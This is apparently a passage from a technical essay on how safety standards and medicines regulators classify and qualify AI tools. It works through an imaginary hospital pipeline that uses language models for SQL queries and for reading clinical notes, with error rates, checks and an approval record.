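IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have their own versions of it. Its 2010 edition sorts tools used in development into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that contributes to the running program, even indirectly.
- T2 tools test or verify, so a fault in one can hide a defect but can't create one.
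- T3 tools produce something that does contribute to the running program, as a compiler does.

A coding assistant is T3, and an assistant that only reviews code is T2. The standard's examples of T1 include text editors and software for managing requirements. That classification made sense when such software only stored what people typed. If the software now contains a model that drafts requirements, the model can introduce an error at the start of development, where Bloomfield and Rushby locate the causes of modern aircraft accidents. A company that keeps the T1 label would overlook this risk.

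ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses AI directly. Its *usage levels* describe the model's place in relation to the safety system.

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | In the safety-related system itself, with automated decisions possible (A1) or not (A2) |
| B1, B2 | Only in the development of that system, with the same distinction for the function that engineers develop with it |
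| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough that it can't affect it |

The coding assistant belongs at level B. Level D resembles a performance-only step because the designer has to show that no model output can reach the part that matters. The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes: those for which existing safety standards suffice, those for which additional methods could fill the gap, and those for which no known methods could.

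A technical report contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in development in early 2025, so anyone who plans to rely on the levels should check its current status.

### Medicines in Europe: the draft Annex 22

European rules for *good manufacturing practice* (GMP) govern how companies make medicines. The draft *Annex 22* would add rules for AI in critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. European regulators wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectors.

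In those uses, the draft accepts only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It says generative AI and large language models should not be used there, but allows them in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft's rules for the models it accepts include much of what a careful designer would do anyway. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria before the test. The people who develop the model must never have had access to the test data, which must include enough examples from each important subgroup. For any change to the model, the system or the process, the company must decide whether to retest. When the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider letting it answer "undecided".

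A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. But the rule doesn't cover whether anyone notices the errors. Suppose a clerk and a model both get 1% of entries wrong, but most of the clerk's errors are typing mistakes that the next step rejects, while most of the model's are plausible values that it accepts. Replacing the clerk would then put more wrong entries into the result.

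Annex 22 is not in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. By June the expected date had slipped to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes* of a meeting on data and AI, 2026). The annex was still a draft in November. For now, AI falls under Annex 11, the general annex on computerised systems, which was last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

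The ban on language models may not last. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban and wanted rules that depend on the risk of each use. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about *guardrails*, controls that would prevent, detect or contain a model's mistakes. EMA's workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions that include how to manage uses where deficiencies are hard to detect but the impact on patients is high, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

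### Medicines in the United States: the FDA's credibility framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks first at the decision a model supports rather than the type of model. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models whose output supports a claim about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes internal work, such as drafting a submission, as long as that work doesn't affect patients, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study.

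The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. *Credibility* here means evidence-based trust in the model's performance in a particular role. The FDA adapted the main ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

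According to a summary by DiMe, a digital-medicine society, the risk assessment combines two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes relative to other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The higher the combined risk, the more evidence the company needs.

Suppose a model inspects photographs of 10,000 vials to confirm that each contains enough of a drug. If the company releases the batch based on the model's output alone, the model's influence is high. If the company also weighs 20 random vials, the influence is lower, although an underfilled vial would be just as harmful. Weighing 20 vials will reveal a fault that left every vial underfilled, but if 1% are underfilled, there is only an 18% chance that the 20 include one. Other evidence should therefore reduce the model's influence only for the errors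 that this evidence can expose.

This guidance is also a draft, and it would not be binding even in its final form. The US health department's listing still labelled the FDA document a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so a search for a newer version may need the new term. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that the two agencies issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. According to the EMA minutes, a shared glossary is planned for the end of the year.

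### Where the schemes disagree

Standards and regulators disagree most sharply on whether good detection removes the need to qualify the tool. Under ISO 26262 it does. Under IEC 61508, according to Slotosch and colleagues, a T3 tool can't avoid qualification, though the standard allows measures that control the effects of a faulty tool when evidence about the tool is missing. DO-178C accepts detection only through the verification it prescribes. In the FDA's framework, other evidence reduces but doesn't eliminate what the company must show about the model.

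ISO 26262's reasoning is better when the check is sound. If the check is only partial, the other schemes' more cautious approach is reasonable, because the tool's own error rate still matters.

They also differ on whether a person's review counts as detection. Urribarri lists manual checks of a tool's inputs and outputs among the ways to manage its risk. Slotosch and colleagues' paper includes, among its low-effort measures, having someone read a log of every call to the compiler, which is monotonous work that people do badly. The draft Annex 22 is stricter. It allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then document that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency. For critical processes, this may mean reviewing every output. Expert reviewers miss many planted errors, so monitoring the reviewer seems the minimum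 a regulator should require.

Even a reliable reviewer can miss a pattern when checking outputs one at a time. Bhandari describes a company whose AI tool rated the risk of production incidents, with the quality team approving each rating. At one site the ratings were always low or medium. The model had been trained on data from a factory that makes sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its incident reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the model rated the risks too low. Each rating looked plausible, and the fault became visible only when someone compared several months of ratings by site. Annex 22 gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup to test separately, and such a test might have exposed the problem before anyone used the tool there.

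The rules differ most in how they treat outputs that vary between runs. Annex 22 would exclude models with such outputs from critical uses. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for tools that give the same output for the same input. The two questions behind ISO 26262 apply unchanged to a tool whose output varies, because they concern the errors a tool could make, not how regularly it makes them.

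Variation makes testing harder. If a fixed model handles an input correctly in a test, it will handle that input correctly again. If a varying model gets an input wrong 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of exposing it. But a fixed model can be wrong in the same way every time, and variation does no harm if a sound checker examines every output. A ban on all varying models therefore excludes some safe uses, although the ban is easy to state and compliance is easy to inspect. The draft doesn't discuss using a model to write a conventional program, which people then test and freeze before production. That program would meet the requirement for identical outputs, so manufacturers may try this approach.

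### Can anyone qualify a language model?

Few publications directly address whether a language model can be qualified as a tool. The case against it follows from what qualification normally involves. Urribarri's list for an ordinary tool begins with its intended use, functions, settings, version, behaviour in abnormal conditions, and known faults with ways around them. A company can fix a language model's use and settings, and its version too if the provider can't change it without notice. But it can't list the model's faults the way a compiler's developers can. Compiler developers can warn users to avoid an option that produces wrong code, but a model's tendency to misunderstand requirements isn't confined to particular settings that users can avoid. The National Academies add that data specify what a machine-learning component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete.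 They expect the usual methods of verifying code to be insufficient for these components and give more weight to monitoring during operation.

The argument for allowing a language model is that regulators already have a way to accept a model that nobody fully understands. For fixed models, Annex 22 requires a limited use, criteria set in advance and testing on representative data. A company could test a frozen language model the same way for one narrow task, repeating each test to allow for variation. Many commenters on the draft want a similar approach, and PharmTech (2026) reports that EMA is reconsidering its position.

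Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models in engineering safety-critical systems by the model's autonomy, its impact, and how observable the resulting work is, and match safeguards to each. They find substantial benefits with safeguards and a significant risk without them, and they warn against both unwarranted rejection and too much trust. Their impact and observability categories are close to the old questions about impact and detection.

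Whether testing can qualify a model depends on the error rate that its use can tolerate. By the 3/α rule, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 samples, while showing one below one in a million takes about 3 million. A company could run the first test on every new version of a model, but hardly the second. Qualification by testing therefore looks feasible for a model that sorts incident reports, but not for one that writes flight-control code at level A. The code-writing model doesn't need to be qualified, however, if the team puts its code through every check that DO-178C requires.

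## A complete pipeline classified, with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients on citalopram, an antidepressant, had a fall last year. Its pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model turns the question into a database query that lists the patients.
2. Another model rewrites the query to run faster.
3. A learned optimiser chooses the order in which the database carries out the query.
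4. A language model reads each patient's clinic notes for the year and marks whether they record a fall.
5. Ordinary code calculates the share.

The hospital is imaginary, and so are its numbers unless a named study supplies them.

### Turning the question into a query

The worst output of step 1 is a valid query that answers a different question. For example, a query for patients on any drug whose name contains "citalopram" also returns patients on escitalopram, a separate drug. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), four of the ten people who used a GPT-4o tool to count the authors named Adam got 39 instead of 21, because their queries also matched the surname Adams. All ten knew some SQL and could read the query before running it.

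The hospital therefore has an analyst compare each query with the question before anyone uses the result. The analyst will miss some faults, so the step is partly checked. (The model's database account can only read data, not change it.)

Suppose 5% of the model's queries are wrong. If 3% of those raise an error, as Hong and colleagues found, and the analyst catches 80% of the rest, the share of all queries that are wrong and accepted is

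0.05 × 0.97 × 0.20 = 0.0097.

That is about 10 wrong queries in 1,000, alongside 950 right ones, so about 1% of accepted queries are wrong.

The 80% is probably optimistic. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, asked 16 people to repair difficult queries that all contained an error. The participants finished 37 repairs, most of them with a language model's help, and 13 of the 37 were still wrong. Most of the hospital's queries will be simpler, but its analyst also has to notice that there is an error. The 5% may be optimistic too, since error rates in large databases can be several times higher.

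| Queries wrong before any check | Share the analyst catches | Wrong among accepted queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 80% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 50% | 7.9% |

The easiest improvement is to settle what the question means before the model writes a query. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that could ask users for clarification. The system asked for it on 24.8% of the questions users composed themselves and 1.8% of those the researchers had fully specified in advance. The most common reason was that the question didn't specify which patients to include. The hospital's written definition should state whether "on citalopram" means that a doctor prescribed the drug or that the patient collected it, for how long, and whether a fall before the first dose counts.

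The analyst's review should start with the choice of patients as well. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) examined a sample of clinical queries by GPT-5-mini, and 54% of the errors were in selecting patients. Another 14% were in the calculations, such as dividing by the wrong total. If the analyst rejects a query, they write a new one by hand, so the model can't keep generating queries until a wrong one passes review.

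### Rewriting the query

A faulty rewrite could count a patient once for every prescription. The hospital can check this step exactly by using a sound equivalence prover and running the original query whenever the prover fails to confirm a rewrite.

Suppose 8% of rewrites are wrong and the prover settles 60% of pairs, whether the rewrite is right or wrong. The results for 1,000 rewrites would be as follows.

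| | Right rewrites | Wrong rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Prover settles the pair | 552, which the pipeline uses | 48, which it rejects |
| Prover can't settle the pair | 368, which it discards | 32, which it discards |

The pipeline misses the speedup from 368 correct rewrites but uses no wrong ones. If it also used the unsettled rewrites, it would run 952 rewrites in total, and 32 of them (3.4%) would be wrong.

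The 8% is within the range that *SQL-RewriteBench* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports for 180 queries. GPT-5.5 changed the result in 3.9% of cases, Kimi-K2.5 in 6.1% and DeepSeek-V4 in 24.4%. The 60% depends heavily on the prover, though a weak prover only makes the step less useful, not less safe. SQLSolver, an established prover, confirmed only 14 of the benchmark's 180 reference rewrites. When Fathollahzadeh and colleagues tried SQLSolver on rewrites by a model, it confirmed 27% on one workload, 7% or 8% on two others and none on the remaining five. Ke and colleagues cite evidence from industry that existing provers can fail on realistic pairs of queries.

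Long and colleagues also tried VeriEQL, which passed 51 of the 180 reference rewrites. But VeriEQL checks databases only up to a chosen size, and they set that size to 1. A check on single-row tables can't reveal that a query counts a patient with two prescriptions twice, so the hospital shouldn't accept such a pass as proof.

Of the 171 GPT-5.5 rewrites that gave the right result, 121 ran slower than the original, typically less than half as fast. The hospital would therefore have to time both versions to know which to keep. That may be worthwhile for a query that runs every night, but the hospital should probably drop step 2 for a question it asks only once.

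The hospital also has to keep step 4 out of the query. Lin and colleagues built a system in which queries can call a language model. Its equivalence check assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, though they acknowledge that real models may not.

### Choosing the execution order

The database returns the same patients whatever order it works in, so step 3 is performance-only, as long as a slow plan can't delay the answer indefinitely. Suppose the database's default plan takes at most 10 minutes. The hospital gives the learned optimiser's plan 5 minutes and then switches to the default, so the query takes at most 15 minutes. The program must discard any rows the abandoned plan returned, or it could count some patients twice. A memory limit protects other users of the database.

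The 5 minutes have to include the time spent choosing a plan. *EXPLAIN Yourself! Finding Query Planner Stalls Across DBMSes* (2026) found queries on each of seven database systems that took more than three minutes to plan, and recommends a fast fallback for such cases. The default is also often the better plan. *RELOAD* (2026) describes a test in which a learned optimiser failed to beat expert plans on 57.7% of queries.

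A small change to the query would put the step in another class. To save reading time, someone might tell the database to stop after the first 2,000 patients, and the execution order would then determine which patients are included. If the database started with the oldest records, those patients would probably be older than average and fall more often. If the hospital wants to read fewer notes, ordinary code should draw a random sample from the full list.

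### Reading the notes

The hospital could avoid step 4 by counting the diagnosis codes for falls, but staff often record only the injury. *Performance of Natural Language Processing versus International Classification of Diseases Codes* (Taseh, Sasanfar and colleagues, 2025) studied patients who had broken a hip in a fall. The codes identified 26% of the falls, while the best model found 98% from the notes. If the hospital's codes also identified only 26% of falls, a true share of 26% would appear as 7%.

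Mistakes in step 4 are silent, because a wrong "no fall" looks like a right one and nobody rereads most of the notes. A sampled correction is therefore used as the control. Suppose the query returns 10,000 patients and the model marks 30% of them. Clinicians read the notes of 500 random patients and find 26 false marks and 6 missed falls, as in the earlier clinic notes example. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share from 30% to 26%, with a margin of 2.1 points at 95% confidence.

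This is the share of patients whose notes record a fall. A patient who fell at home and told nobody counts as not having fallen, even if the model makes no mistakes reading the notes. The written definition should include this limitation, because checking against the notes cannot correct it.

Step 5 has no learned component, but its code is part of the trusted base and needs tests with answers worked out by hand. One test should cover patients whose notes the model failed to process. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, the model's safety filters blocked 3 of 1,020 hospital notes because they mentioned violence or self-harm. At that rate, about 30 of the 10,000 patients would have no mark. The code should count these patients separately, since recording them as "no fall" would hide the failures.

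### Why the errors don't combine into one figure

Steps 2 and 3 take time but add no error to the answer. Step 4 leaves a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points, and step 1 leaves about a 1% chance that the answer belongs to another question. Adding these to report "26%, plus or minus 3.1" would be a mistake, because the 1% is a probability and the 2.1 is a distance.

Suppose the query included 6,000 patients on escitalopram, of whom 13% fell. The share among all 16,000 patients is then about 21%, and the pipeline might report an interval of 19% to 23%. The right answer, 26%, is well outside that interval. The clinicians can't detect the mistake from their sample, because it comes from the same wrong list. Reading more notes would only narrow the interval around 21%.

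The interval misses the right share 5% of the time when the query is right, and 1% of accepted queries are wrong, so adding the two gives at most about a 6% chance of a misleading interval. But the interval's misses are mostly near misses, while a wrong query can produce an error of any size. The sum also combines a figure that follows from random sampling with one that depends on two guesses, and on the table's most pessimistic guesses it would be 13%.

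The hospital should therefore report the interval with the condition it depends on: "26% (24% to 28%), if the query selected the right patients". It should put the definition and the name of the person who checked the query beside the interval.

### Where the next hour of checking should go

Suppose a clinician needs two minutes to read a patient's notes. Another hour of reading adds 30 patients to the 500 and reduces the margin of error from 2.13 to 2.07 points. The estimate would be about 0.03 points closer to the truth on average.

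Suppose an hour spent on the query halves the chance that it is wrong, and a wrong query shifts the answer by 5 points, as in the escitalopram example. If that chance starts at 1%, the average gain is 0.5% of 5 points, which is also about 0.03. If it starts at 7.9%, the average gain is 0.2 points, about seven times as much. The next hour should go to the query, because its error rate is the less certain of the two and could easily be higher than 1%. (If clinicians had read the notes of only 100 patients, reading 30 more would bring the estimate about 0.25 points closer, so they should do that first.) An hour on step 2 or 3 can't make the answer more accurate.

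The analyst can use the hour to write a second query from the written definition without looking at the model's. For a single report, the two queries only need to return the same patients today. If they don't, some equivalence tools can produce a small example database on which the queries differ, and a clinician can say which result is right. *Bound to be Complete* suggests such tools for comparing models' queries with reference queries. The analyst can also ask the pharmacy how many patients take citalopram. A count near 10,000 would reveal the 6,000 extra patients within minutes.

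If the clinicians keep reading, they should fix the number of notes in advance, because being able to stop at any time requires extra checking, as it did in the betting test. In a test on news headlines, the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide. An ordinary random sample of 616, with no model, would have given an interval about 8 points wide.

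### If the hospital wants a list of patients to call

Suppose the hospital decides to phone every patient who fell and review their medication. The models and the database stay the same, but now each individual mark matters, and correcting the total doesn't help.

Judging by the sample, about 520 of the 3,000 marked patients have notes that record no fall, and the model has missed about 120 patients who did fall. A nurse who calls one of the 520 will usually discover the mistake within a minute, but nobody calls the 120, so step 4 is now only partly checked. Rereading the notes of all 7,000 unmarked patients would take 233 hours. Having the model mark doubtful cases as well would take less time, but it would lead to more needless calls.

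As in screening for a rare disease, a larger share of flagged cases are false alarms when the event is rarer. The model that read hospital admission notes was used to find patients who had recently lived in a care facility. At one hospital, it found 97% of them and correctly cleared 98% of the others, but only 78% of the patients it flagged were real cases, because just 7.5% of all patients were. At another hospital, where 4.5% of patients were real cases and the model correctly cleared 93% of the others, only 40% of the patients it flagged were real cases.

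The other steps change too. A query that leaves out some of the citalopram patients could still give roughly the right share, but those patients would get no call. If the nurses work from the top of the list and reach only 500 patients a week, the execution order can also determine who waits, because it can change the order in which the database returns the names. Step 3 is then no longer performance-only, unless the query sorts the patients by urgency. Step 2 stays exactly checked only if the prover compares the order of the rows as well as their content.

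### What should trigger a new classification

The hospital should reclassify a step when a change affects what a wrong output can do or what would catch it. The clearest case is a new use for the result, such as the list of calls. Other cases are a row limit, a deadline shorter than 15 minutes, and the analyst's departure, after which mistakes in step 1 would go unnoticed except in the few queries that raise an error. A change to the database can undermine step 2, because a proof may depend on a rule, such as "each patient appears once", that the new version doesn't enforce.

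Other changes don't change the class but make the measurements out of date. Step 4 needs a new sample if it gets a new model or is used at a new hospital, as the care-facility study shows. It also needs one if the model's instructions change. When the researchers in that study revised the instructions for the second hospital, the share of flagged patients who were real cases rose from 40% to 52%, but the model missed one more of the 48 real cases.

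In step 3, growth in the data can make bad plans more common. *LIMAO* (2025) counted the plans from a learned optimiser that ran for more than 512 seconds. On one benchmark, the number rose from 127 to 949 when the amount of data changed, though on another it rose only from 54 to 67. With the time limit in place, such plans delay the hospital by only minutes, but frequent timeouts would be a reason to retrain the optimiser or turn it off.

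### The record

| Step | Class and reason | Control | What can still go wrong | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question to query | Partly checked: the analyst catches some wrong queries | Written definition, analyst's review, second query, pharmacy's count, read-only access | About 1% of accepted queries answer another question, perhaps up to 8% | The analyst, the model or the database's tables change |
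| 2. Rewrite | Exactly checked: a sound prover examines every rewrite | The original query runs unless the prover confirms the rewrite | Lost speed | The database's rules or the prover change. Drop the step if the query runs only once |
| 3. Execution order | Performance-only: every order returns the same patients | 5 minutes including planning, then the default plan; memory limit | A delay of up to 5 minutes | Someone adds a row limit or a tighter deadline, or timeouts become frequent |
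| 4. Reading notes | Silent: nobody rereads most of the notes | Clinicians read 500 random patients' notes and correct the total | A margin of 2.1 points; about 640 patients with a wrong mark; falls that no note records | The model, its instructions, the hospital or the style of the notes changes |
| 5. Calculation | No learned component | Tests with hand-worked answers, separate count of unread patients | Faults in cases that nobody tested | The code or the formula changes |
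| Whole pipeline | Approved for reporting a share, not for choosing patients to call | The definition and the analyst's name appear with the result | The interval of 24% to 28% holds only if the query is right | Anyone wants to use the result for another purpose |
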